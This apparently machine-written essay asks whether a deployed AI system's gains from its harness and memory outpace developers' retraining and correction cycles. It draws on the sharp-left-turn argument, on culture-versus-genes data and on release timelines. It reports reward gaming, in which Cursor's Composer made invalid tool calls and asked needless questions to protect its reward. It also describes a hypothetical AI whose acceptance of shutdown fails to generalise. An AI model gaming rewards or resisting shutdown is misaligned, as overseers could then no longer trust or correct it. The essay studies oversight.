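# Model retraining cycles and the growth of AI capability after release

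## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies train and release language models, and other firms build systems on top of them. Training is the developer's main way to shape a model's behavior. After release, the model normally stays the same until the next version, but the system around it keeps changing. Firms rewrite the instructions, add tools and let the system keep notes on its own work. Any of these changes can make the system more capable while the developer prepares the next model. Some writers on AI safety fear that capabilities could grow this way faster than training can keep them in check, and they base their argument on human evolution.

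Suppose a bank's customer-service agent runs on a model released two months ago. The agent looks up the bank's policies, talks to customers and changes their accounts. After each case it writes down what worked or what went wrong, and it searches those notes during the next case. The notes keep growing, though the model hasn't changed since its release. From them, the agent may learn to do something the developer never tested, or pick up a habit the developer would want to remove. Which changes faster, the agent or the developer's ability to correct it?

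Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested something close to this, using a memory system that their own company makes. Their agent handled the same 97 simulated banking cases four times, with about 700 policy documents to search. One version kept nothing between rounds. Another wrote a rule after each conversation, such as "when the customer's situation is this, do that", and was also given the correct steps after a failure. With Mistral Large as the model, the version without rules solved 6 cases in the first round and stayed at about that level. The version that wrote rules solved 9 in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23. The result concerns recurring problems under good conditions, because the cases repeated and the feedback was always right, whereas a real bank's feedback arrives late and is sometimes wrong.

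### What training sets, and what surrounds it

A language model is a neural network, and its *weights* are the numbers that fix how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A large model has billions of them. Training sets them by gradient descent. The model produces an output, a formula scores how far the output is from the target, and a calculation shows, for every weight, in which direction a small change would reduce the error. The training program then moves all the weights a little way in that direction and repeats the process a great many times:

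$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The first large training run, on an enormous body of text, takes weeks or months and produces a model that can continue almost any passage. *Post-training* is the training that follows. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer and for solutions that a program can check. Much of the model's behavior comes from this stage, including how it uses tools and what it refuses to do. Developers also do much of their work on alignment at this stage, which means getting a system to pursue what its makers and users intend.

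Developers could in principle keep adjusting the weights of a deployed model every day. Most organisations don't, according to Tablan and colleagues, because the training infrastructure is expensive, new training can wipe out old skills, and every update requires a new round of evaluation and safety tests.

While a model is in use, its output depends on its weights and its *context*, the text it is given at each step. The context may include instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier actions. It can change the output completely, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model is the same after a conversation as it was before.

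The *harness* assembles that context and acts on the model's output. It is everything around a model that makes it an agent: instructions, tools, memory, skills (written procedures for particular jobs) and control code. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it similarly and includes the decisions about when to check a result, how to recover from a failure and when to stop. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues use the formula agent = model + harness, and they read the source code of eleven coding agents to see what the harnesses contain. The smallest harness has about 100 lines of code and one tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools, a permission system and ways to start further agents. The term "harness engineering", for the work of designing and improving such software, came into use in February 2026. "Scaffold" means nearly the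 same as "harness", but a benchmark's "evaluation harness" is a program that runs an agent through a set of tests.

*External memory* is the part of the harness that matters most in the bank's case. It is a store outside the weights that an agent writes to and reads from in later sessions. Some products already have it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in IBM's agent products that draws one to three short lessons from each of an agent's past runs, merges near-duplicates and supplies the result to the agent on later tasks. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that runs between sessions to review past ones and tidy the agent's memory.

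A *deployment-time gain* is an improvement in what a deployed system can do while its weights stay fixed. A longer file of notes is not by itself a gain. Jayaram and colleagues gave the model GLM-5 all 72 guidelines drawn from its own runs, and it completed 87.5% of the test tasks, the same as without them. Notes can also cause failures. Another agent's notes included a lesson, drawn from many runs, to stop fetching a long list at the first page that was not full. The agent assumed that a full page held 20 items, but the service sent 5 at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without memory. The engineers fixed this by rewording the lesson.

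### Two ways to change what a system does

That repair did not change the model's weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) base their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, on a division of the agent into the model's weights $\theta$ and the scaffold $\Sigma$, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An update can replace $\theta_t$ with $\theta_{t+1}$, or $\Sigma_t$ with $\Sigma_{t+1}$. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the weights as slower and more stable, with benefits across many tasks, and changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to undo.

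Deployment-time gains may later be trained into a model's weights. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) uses the phrase "post-training ate the harness" for the hypothesis that developers now train models to do what a harness once had to supply, such as recovering from a failed step or judging when a result is good enough. If this is right, part of what looks like a deployment-time gain on one model is already in the next model at release. This remains a hypothesis, and it concerns coding agents.

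The bank can change only what surrounds the model, but the developer can also change the model's weights. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small fault for which OpenAI used both routes. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A check of its verbal tics showed that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. This did not look alarming, and the habit grew. Around March 2026, after GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced it to a reward meant to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward had been favouring answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent, noticed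 the habit at once. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to suppress it, while the repair to the weights had to wait for a later model.

The *release interval* is the time between two successive models in the same product line. The *response delay* is the time from a behaviour's first appearance in use to a corrected system serving the same users. A short release interval did not bring a short response delay in this case, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both came out after the first clear sighting of the goblins and both had the habit. Some of the delay had little to do with training, because it was spent deciding that the matter was worth pursuing and then finding the cause. An instruction can also end the delay well before new weights do, at least for users whose harness contains it. The goblins came from training and were mostly harmless. They are evidence of how long a correction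 can take, but not of how fast a deployed agent improves.

### The sharp left turn

Slow corrections are an ordinary nuisance in software, but an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, suggests they could be more serious in AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that at some point an AI system will begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained in, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its alignment to prove shallow at the same time and fail to carry over. He called this the *sharp left turn*.

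Soares illustrates it with an imaginary company that trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue the goals its operators describe and to let them remove it from a game, and the operators conclude that alignment was easy. Then its abilities grow rapidly. The training that made its beliefs more accurate still works in the new situations, but the training that made it accept shutdown does not. Soares expects this asymmetry because accurate thinking helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training strengthen the same general skill. That skill can serve any goal, and he sees no comparably strong pressure towards the developer's goals.

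Soares's evidence is a single case, human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and they evolved hunger and sexual desire because these helped them survive and reproduce. Humans were never selected for their ability to build rockets, but they used the same brains to reach the moon. When people came to understand what selection had been "for", they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms and went on enjoying food. Soares adds that he does not chiefly mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself. Humans became much more capable than other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds.

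Speed plays little part in that version, but it matters in a second version of the same history, in which genes produced brains, brains produced culture, and culture changed too fast for genes to keep up. What an animal learns mostly dies with it, but humans pass on some of what they learn, so knowledge accumulates over generations in which genes hardly change. By a rough estimate, culture has changed several orders of magnitude faster than genes. Natural selection can't act sooner because it works only through differences in the number of surviving children. Soares mentions culture only as a point his critics raise, that it may explain human success in a way that would not repeat itself in AI.

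In the case of AI, training corresponds to the genes, and the notes, tools and procedures that a deployed system accumulates correspond to culture. The developer's delay matters because if a system can change a lot from the one its developer trained and tested before any correction reaches it, the developer is in roughly the position of the genes. If corrections arrive before the system has changed much, that part of the analogy fails, however quickly the notes accumulate. Soares grants that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee trouble and adjust the training, but he doubts that current proposals make good use of this advantage.

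A short delay would not refute Soares, because a developer who can retrain every week gains little if the retraining fails to hold in new situations, which is what he expects. Comparing the two speeds can test only the argument from timing. How much timing matters depends on whether anyone is watching, since the response delay ends only if someone notices the behaviour. The later review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the dispute over whether capability or alignment generalises further to different assumptions about how much AI systems act on their own and how much people supervise them.

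### Rate, delay and size

Arguments about this race tend to confuse three quantities: how fast each process changes, how long the slower one takes to respond, and how large the change is by the time it responds.

The rate that matters is the change in what a system can do per unit of time, with both processes measured on the same tasks. Rates are easiest to get wrong because updates are easy to count. The bank's agent may write two hundred notes in a day and its developer may release four models in a year, but the ratio of those numbers means very little. GLM-5 had 72 guidelines and gained nothing from them, while a single new model can change what every system built on it can do.

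Even a correct rate leaves the outcome open. If $r(t)$ is the gain per day at time $t$ after the behaviour first appears, and $D$ is the response delay in days, the change by the time the correction arrives is

$$\Delta = \int_0^D r(t)\,dt$$

which equals rate times delay only if the rate holds steady. In the banking experiment it didn't: the number of solved cases doubled between the first round and the second, then slipped, then rose again.

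Neither an agent's initial rate of improvement nor its developer's response time is enough on its own to determine how much the agent will gain before corrections arrive. In an invented example, one agent learns to handle two new kinds of case a day for ten days and then stops improving, and its developer takes 100 days to respond. A second agent learns two new kinds a week without levelling off, and its developer takes 200 days. The first agent initially improves seven times as fast, but it gains only 20 kinds of case before its corrections arrive, while the second gains about 57. If the second developer took 30 days instead, its agent would gain only 8 or 9.

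Judging the size of the change also means considering what kind of change it is. If the model learns to answer fifty more routine card queries, the developer's safety tests may still be as good as they were on release day, but one new ability, such as finding a way to move money without the usual approval, could make them obsolete.

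## How far culture outran genetic change in humans

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, estimated in 2023 that human culture advances about 100,000 times faster than human genes. Measurements of old tools and animal bodies give much smaller ratios, from about 1.5 over a year to about 6 over a thousand years. These figures concern different things, so anyone comparing human history with AI needs to know which one an argument relies on. Neither shows how long genes take to respond to a cultural change, but the spread of adult milk digestion after people took up dairying is a well-documented example of that delay.

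### Pope's estimate

Pope starts from the fact that some of what people learn survives after they die. Human knowledge can therefore grow at a pace that depends on how fast brains learn, which is much faster than selection changes genes.

He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. With 31,536,000 seconds in a year, one person's brain then makes

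$$2 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates per generation. Selection makes one update in the same time. Pope then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters humanity's lasting stock of knowledge. That leaves about 126,000 brain updates for every genetic one, or roughly 100,000.

Written out in full, the calculation has four factors:

$$R = u \times T \times f \times v$$

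Here $u$ is the number of brain updates per second, $T$ is the length of a generation in seconds, $f$ is the share of learning that lasts, and $v$ is the number of generations of selection that one brain update is worth. Pope multiplies only the first three, which amounts to setting $v$ to 1. He thinks this probably understates brain learning relative to genetic change, because he expects a brain to gain more from each update than selection gains from each generation.

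Reasonable changes to $T$ barely change the estimate. $u$ and $f$ are guesses, and either could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate depends most on $v$, which could be wrong by much more. Culture is about 126 times faster than genes if a brain update is worth a thousandth of a generation of selection, but only about as fast if it is worth a hundred-thousandth.

Ancient DNA gives some idea of how much selection changes a population in one generation. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) examined the genomes of 15,836 people who lived over the past 18,000 years. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly favoured one variant, and signs of several thousand more. The typical advantage was small, about 0.9% per generation. With that advantage, a variant at 50% frequency would gain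 only about 0.2 percentage points in a generation. But such changes were happening at hundreds of places at once across a whole population, and the next generation inherited them without having to be taught.

A typical half-second of brain activity seems small compared with this. It may record where somebody put down a cup, a memory that may be gone by evening. A few updates are worth far more, such as the one in which someone first understood that a hot fire could get copper out of rock. Pope also counts the updates of a single brain, while selection acts on the whole population. Adding up the updates of all brains wouldn't solve this, because it would count much of the same learning repeatedly, since most people spend their childhood learning the same language and skills as their neighbours. It isn't clear that any single number could express $v$, because brain and genetic updates change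 such different things.

The figure of 100,000 combines a count of learning steps with a guess about their value, so it shouldn't be used in calculations as a measured rate. Pope didn't need a precise figure to explain why human progress sped up so sharply. His explanation was that, under evolution, nearly everything each generation learned had been lost. He thinks that AI training has no waste on that scale, and that human history therefore gives little evidence about whether AI will jump suddenly.

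### Raising a level and raising a growth rate

This explanation requires that other animals pass on very little, which Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, disputes. Many animals pass on information without genes. Parents teach their young, who also imitate them. Hormones and conditions before birth affect how offspring develop, microbes travel from parent to child, and beavers leave dams for later generations. Kulveit argues that such channels are so useful that they have evolved many times. He also points to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do the same. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey's cortex behave this way, which suggests to him that a young monkey could copy a great deal from its parents. He finds it suspicious that so many species had the means to pass on more learning but didn't, if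 doing so would have brought an enormous advantage.

Pope replied that these channels were roughly saturated. Each generation of animals receives about as much from its parents as the parents received from theirs, so the advantage over what genes alone would provide stays constant. In humans the amount passed on kept increasing, so what people learned in their lifetimes began to add to the rate of progress.

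A simple model shows the difference. Let $K_n$ be what generation $n$ knows beyond its genes, $\delta$ the share that drops out each time one generation takes over from another, and $L$ the amount that each generation adds:

$$K_{n+1} = (1-\delta)K_n + L$$

Suppose a troop of apes invents 10 tricks per generation and forgets a fifth of the tricks it knows. The number it knows will approach 50 and level off, because at 50 it forgets as many as it invents. If the apes become better teachers and forget only a tenth, the limit rises to 100. The troop will seem to progress rapidly for some generations, but its growth will still end.

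Knowledge can keep growing if the amount each generation adds increases with the amount it already has, as when smiths use old tools to make better ones. If each generation adds 12% to the existing stock of knowledge and loses 10%, the stock grows by 2% per generation for as long as those percentages hold. If it loses 13% instead, the stock shrinks. A small change in teaching or inventiveness can therefore determine whether a species' knowledge keeps growing.

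Kulveit argued that a monkey's brain could take in more from its parents than it does, so the animals' channels were not full. He thought the limit more likely exists because the drawbacks of further copying outweigh its benefits. He suspected that something other than the quantity of information changed in humans. One candidate is symbolic language, which he compared to connecting modems to an old telephone line so that the same wire carries far more. Another is culture itself, as a second evolutionary process that runs across many brains and discovers things such as fire and trade. Pope answered that humans are still an obvious outlier in how much they transmit, and that the unused learning in his account was necessary for the jump but might not have been sufficient. Kulveit thought this version was harder to refute and less informative about AI.

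Pope has the stronger argument about levels and growth rates. A long list of ways animals inherit information doesn't show that their knowledge accumulates. His account of the cause is weaker, because neither he nor Kulveit has data on how much of their capacity to pass on information animals were using. The cause matters for how people use the analogy with AI. If human progress sped up because people passed on more and more information, researchers could watch for the same change in AI by measuring how much one system passes to the next. If it sped up because of one invention, such as language, they might get very little warning.

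The banking experiment of Tablan and colleagues ran four rounds of the same cases, so it can't show whether the rules raised the agent's performance or started a process in which each rule makes the next one easier to find.

### Rates from tools and animal bodies

Measured rates avoid the problem of what a brain update is worth, because they compare results. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in technologies from the archaeological literature and set them beside 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. The technologies included arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes, window glass and longhouses. He used only traits with a simple measurement, such as length or thickness, and expressed every rate in *darwins*:

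$$d = \frac{|\ln x_2 - \ln x_1|}{\Delta t}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average measurements at the start and end, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithms make the rate depend on proportional change, so a house and a pot that both grow by a tenth over the same time have the same rate. If the walls of a region's pots thicken from 6.0 to 6.6 millimetres in a century, the rate is about 950 darwins.

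The plain averages were 4,709 darwins for technologies and 3,187 for animals, but Perreault warns against comparing them directly, because rates come out higher over shorter intervals. If the pots in the example return to 6.0 millimetres in the following century, the rate is about 950 darwins for each century but zero for the two centuries together. Long intervals average out such reversals. A trait that has settled near its best size also stops changing, so its measured rate falls as the interval lengthens. Biologists already knew that rates in animals depend on the interval in this way, and Perreault found the same in technologies. This partly explains why culture seems to have sped up recently, since archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely and so measure them over shorter intervals.

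He therefore fitted a line to each group and compared the lines at the same interval. They meet at an interval of about a month, at a change of about 1%. Beyond that the technologies pull ahead:

| Interval | Animal bodies | Technologies | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6% change) | 349 darwins (42% change) | 5.7 |

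The ratio grows roughly as the fifth root of the interval. Extending the lines to 10,000 years would give a ratio of about 9, still four orders of magnitude below Pope's figure.

These ratios are probably too low for culture as a whole. When one kind of pot replaces a very different one, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local people changed their methods or other people moved in, and Perreault's sample is likely to miss such cases. The measurements also reveal little about what people could do, since an iron arrowhead can be exactly as long as the stone one it replaced. Perreault leaves open whether the results extend to institutions, social norms or information technology. But culture sometimes changes very little, and he mentions that Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

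Of this work's findings, the interval effect applies most directly to AI. In the banking experiment, the agent with rules gained 9 cases between the first round and the second, but an average of fewer than 5 per round over the whole run. Comparing an agent's gains over its best week with a developer's over a year will therefore overstate how fast the agent improves.

*Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) suggests that years may be the wrong unit for measuring cultural change. Mutations arrive at a roughly constant rate per year, but cultural change depends on how many people there are and how much they exchange. Because of cities and communication networks, far more exchange happens in a modern year than in a Neolithic one. Measured per unit of exchange, modern cultural change would look much slower. This correction is sensible for studying whether people have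 become more inventive, but it is less useful for comparing how fast culture and genes change, since both have the same number of years in which to do so.

### Songs, cars and finches

*The pace of modern culture* (2020), by the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues, reported an even smaller gap. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they tracked 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 clinical articles from a British medical journal. They measured how fast many traits changed in each group, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the subjects of novels, and compared those rates with the rates for animals that biologists had watched for decades, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. The songs, cars, novels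 and articles changed at about the same pace as many of the animals.

Leroi thinks much of the cultural change people notice is movement around a slowly shifting average. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, starts to sound fresh again and comes back. His team suggests that people's preference for the familiar keeps culture near its average, as natural selection can keep a body near its best size.

The study's data narrowed the measured gap between cultural and biological evolution in two ways. The animals were relatively fast-evolving, because biologists had chosen to study them in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades. The study also had no data on computers or phones. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Leroi said that computers would almost certainly turn out to evolve very fast compared with living things.

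Perreault objected in the same article that the animals had generations of about a year. Selection can act once per generation, so a moth population can change about twenty times as often as a human one. He thought cultural change should be compared with the pace expected of a species whose generations last as long as ours. Leroi replied that songs have short generations too, since about a year passes between a song and the songs it inspires. He agreed that even the slowest cultural objects in his study change faster than human biology.

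Perreault is right for the argument from timing. Moth genes can't correct human behaviour, so how fast moths evolve doesn't affect whether human genes could keep up with human culture. His 2012 paper had already included a version of this test, which measured change per generation instead of per year, assumed a human generation of 20 years and left out fossil data. Technologies changed faster at every interval, by roughly 35 to 40 times according to the coefficients of his fitted lines. That is the most relevant measured ratio for comparing human culture with human genes, though the cultural data come from pots and arrowheads.

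### Milk, and how long the genes took

Some dates from the history of adult milk drinking help show how long people lived with a new habit before their genes adjusted to it. Ratios of 40 or 100,000 don't measure that delay. Babies make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk. Most mammals stop making much lactase after weaning, and so did nearly all humans before dairying. Most northern Europeans now carry a variant near the lactase gene that keeps adults producing the enzyme.

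*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) combined ancient DNA with about 7,000 traces of animal fat from prehistoric pots. The oldest milk residues come from north-western Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC, and farmers brought dairying to Europe as they spread through it. The earliest known person with the genetic variant that lets adults digest milk sugar lived around 4700 to 4600 BC. The variant became reasonably common only by about 2000 BC, some 4,500 years, or about 160 generations, after the middle of the seventh millennium. In that time, people in Europe and Asia began to use wheels, bronze and writing.

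The variant continued to spread long after that. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* found that 72% of people in a medieval German sample could digest milk as adults, close to the share in Germany and Austria today, which suggests that the variant had reached roughly its present frequency there by AD 1200. The earlier dates are less secure. According to *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, many studies filled gaps in damaged DNA by comparison with modern genomes, which can produce errors at the site of this variant.

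The delay was this long even though selection for the variant was unusually strong. When selection favours a variant with frequency $p$ by $s$ per generation, its log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by about $s$ each generation. Going from 1% to 50% therefore takes about $4.6/s$ generations. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* put $s$ at 1.94% for the milk variant, the strongest signal in its main analysis. At that rate, the rise takes 237 generations, or about 6,600 years with generations of 28 years. At the 0.86% that Akbari and colleagues found to be typical, it would take about 15,000 years, longer than people have farmed.

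Conditions can also change while the genes are still adjusting. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%. They suggest that different diseases may have been common in the two periods. If so, selection favored the variant for thousands of years and then acted against it.

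The start of the delay for milk is hard to date because selection may not have begun with the first milk drinkers. Milk does little harm to healthy adults who lack the variant. In a large British health database, about 92% of such people mainly drank ordinary cow's milk, and they were no more likely to die early or have fewer children. The dairying study proposes that milk became dangerous during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea could kill someone who was already weak. Its models support this. The amount of milk in the pots explained the variant's spread no better than constant selection did, while swings in population size, a stand-in for famine, made the genetic data 689 times more probable. The harm may therefore have begun well after people started drinking milk. The delay would be shorter if measured from the first harm, but nobody knows when that was.

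People could also change how they prepared milk, which was faster than their genes could change. Fermenting milk into yogurt or cheese removes much of the lactose, and the Armenian study suggests that early dairy consumers relied on this and similar methods. Such practices can weaken selection for lactose tolerance, and in some places the genes have hardly changed. Callaway (2022) notes in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* that milk drinking is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, though lactose tolerance was never common there.

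South Asia produces more dairy than any other region. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (Kerdoncuff, Marohn et al., 2025) analysed about 8,000 genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh and found that in most groups, the frequency of the gene variant that lets adults digest milk simply reflects how much ancestry people have from herders who migrated from the Eurasian steppe. Only two groups, the Toda and the Gujjar, showed strong signs of selection for the variant since that migration. Both are herding peoples, and about 90% of their members can digest milk as adults.

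## How long developers take to correct a deployed model

AI developers take anywhere from days to more than a year to correct a deployed model, and how often they release new models explains little of that variation. In 2025 OpenAI reversed a bad update to ChatGPT within about five days, although it was then updating the model only about every ten weeks. The goblin problem lasted for months, even though OpenAI released new models in the meantime.

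### The steps of a correction

The response delay starts when a fault first appears in use. Somebody has to notice it, and the developer has to find its cause, write new training examples or change a reward, then train, test and release the new model. Even after the release, the fault persists for customers who stay on the old version. Anyone measuring the delay should date each step separately, because a total of, say, 150 days doesn't show whether faster training would help.

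OpenAI took about four months to notice and diagnose the goblin habit. GPT-5.5, which still had it, came out on 23 April, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By then the habit was about five months old, and faster training would have saved little of that time.

Measuring the delay requires rules for when it starts and ends. Developers often try a new version on a small group of users first, and the delay starts when a fault appears in that trial, even if the public doesn't encounter it until weeks later. Customers move to the corrected version gradually, so it is better to report both the days until half of all use has moved and the days until nine-tenths has, because the last tenth can take longer than all the other steps together.

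### Why frequent releases can hide slow corrections

Model developers work on several models at once, so they can release models more often than the time spent on each would suggest, just as a car factory can finish a car every minute although each car spends many hours on the line. Developers can add a correction only to models that haven't yet passed the stage where it belongs. GPT-5.5 had the goblins because it was already past that stage when the correction was ready.

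Let $I$ be the release interval, and let $P$ be the time from the last moment at which a correction can enter a model to the day that model ships. A correction that is ready just in time waits for $P$ days. One that narrowly misses its chance waits for $P + I$. If corrections become ready at random moments, the average wait is

$$W = P + \frac{I}{2}$$

Suppose the bank's customer-service agent starts promising refunds that the bank's policy forbids. The bank and the developer take 21 days to notice, 14 to find the cause and 7 to write training examples. Training, testing and shipping take 42 days. The developer releases a model every 60 days, which adds an average wait of 30 days, and the bank needs 35 days to switch. The average delay is then 21 + 14 + 7 + (42 + 30) + 35 = 149 days. Doubling the pace of releases would save only 15 days. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, has predicted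 a new model every day by early 2027. At that pace, the average delay would still be about 120 days.

Developers rarely publish anything like $P$. The gap between a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and its release gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to get from data to release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Fable 5, which came out more than four months later, on 9 June, and a cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which came out between two and three months later, on 1 September. Opus 5, with a cutoff of May according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, took about two months. These figures may overstate the wait for a correction to behaviour, which developers usually make later, in post-training. They also leave out the time it takes to discover that a correction is needed.

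### Release intervals within one product line

An animation that spread on X on 22 September 2026 showed the major models OpenAI and Anthropic had released since ChatGPT. By its count, the two companies together released one every 73 days in 2023 and one every 18 days in 2026. Between the start of 2026 and that date, 新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI, or one every 19 days. Including at least 28 models from ten Chinese developers shortened the average interval to about six days.

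These numbers combine different product lines, so they measure how busy the industry is as a whole. A bank that uses Anthropic's Opus gets no correction from a new OpenAI model, or even from a new model in Anthropic's more expensive Fable line, unless it switches to that line. How long it waits for a correction depends on the time between Opus releases.

Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dates the start of the Fable line to 9 June. The dates for the other models come from reports published at the time. Opus 5 launched on 24 July (Willison, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and Opus 5.5 appeared on 22 September (Campbell, *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, 2026). The date for Fable 5.1 comes from IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, and the date for Fable 5.2 comes from Marshall's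 *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (2026).

| Line | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 4.8, 28 May | 5, 24 July | 57 days |
| Opus | 5, 24 July | 5.5, 22 September | 60 days |
| Fable | 5, 9 June | 5.1, 1 September | 84 days |
| Fable | 5.1, 1 September | 5.2, 9 November | 69 days |
| Sonnet | 4.6, about 17 February | 5, by 30 June | about 133 days at most |

The starting date for Sonnet is an inference from the earliest retirement date for Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists as 17 February 2027, and from Anthropic's usual promise of about a year of service. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) carries a correction dated 30 June, so Sonnet 5 was out by then.

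A customer who used a single model line waited between two and four months for a new model, several times longer than the widely shared count suggests. The company-wide average time between releases can also fall while that customer's wait stays the same. By 新智元's count, Anthropic released a model every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days in the second, but the interval between Opus models went from 57 days to 60. Anthropic's releases appeared to speed up partly because it was running more lines at once.

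Many of these releases are also small. IT之家, citing the CNBC report, quotes Noah Faro of the finance start-up Farsight as saying that most of the new models in the first week of September were point updates, which improve an existing model instead of building one from scratch. These updates are less impressive advances, but they can correct a model just as well because they can include new post-training, the stage where a developer would remove an unwanted behavior.

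### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can ship a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, calls the method *real-time reinforcement learning*. Cursor first used it on Tab, its autocomplete model.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where a program sets a task and checks the result. These environments reproduce a computer fairly well, but they are much worse at reproducing a user who gives instructions, changes their mind or rejects an edit. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate the user.

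Each cycle starts with the version of the model that users already have. The editor records what users do with the model's output, and Cursor's systems collect billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from these sessions. The systems turn users' reactions into rewards, and a training run then adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the updated model, including on its own CursorBench, to see whether anything has become significantly worse, and deploys it if the results are good.

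The short cycle also helps training. Because Cursor collects new data after each update, the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. With older data, it would learn from a different version's successes and mistakes. Jackson and colleagues say this would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, so each update needs a great many sessions.

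Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of the model. Edits by the retrained model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% sooner. These gains are modest but useful. It is unclear how many retraining cycles they took, so no one can calculate a gain per day. The training also probably rewarded something close to the edit and complaint measures, so they are weak evidence that the model improved in ways users' reactions didn't capture.

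Composer also learned to game its rewards twice. In one case, the exploit involved the calls it makes to tools, such as those that read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any session that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded session could not lower its reward.

Some invented numbers show why this paid. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure −1 and a discarded session 0. If the model has probability $p$ of succeeding, an honest attempt earns on average

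$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

which is below zero whenever $p$ is less than one half. On all those tasks a broken call is the better choice. Cursor repaired this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example they then earn −1, and an honest attempt always does at least as well.

The other case was harder to fix. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Cursor couldn't count every question as a failure, because it wants the model to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking another question worse than making a risky edit, so without a change, the share of sessions with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward until the share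 settled.

Jackson and colleagues give no dates for either habit, so we can't tell how long each lasted or how long Cursor took to respond. The five hours measure only how soon engineers can release new weights once they know what to change. In the second case, someone still had to notice that the edit rate was falling, work out why, and design a reward that permitted useful questions. The same retraining loop can also spread a new bad habit within hours.

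Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people who need working code complain, so each attempt to game the reward in effect becomes a bug report. This argument works well for faults that annoy users but is weaker for faults that users like or never see, and the claim depends on the reward capturing what users want. An agent that quietly weakened a program's security might leave its users satisfied for a long time.

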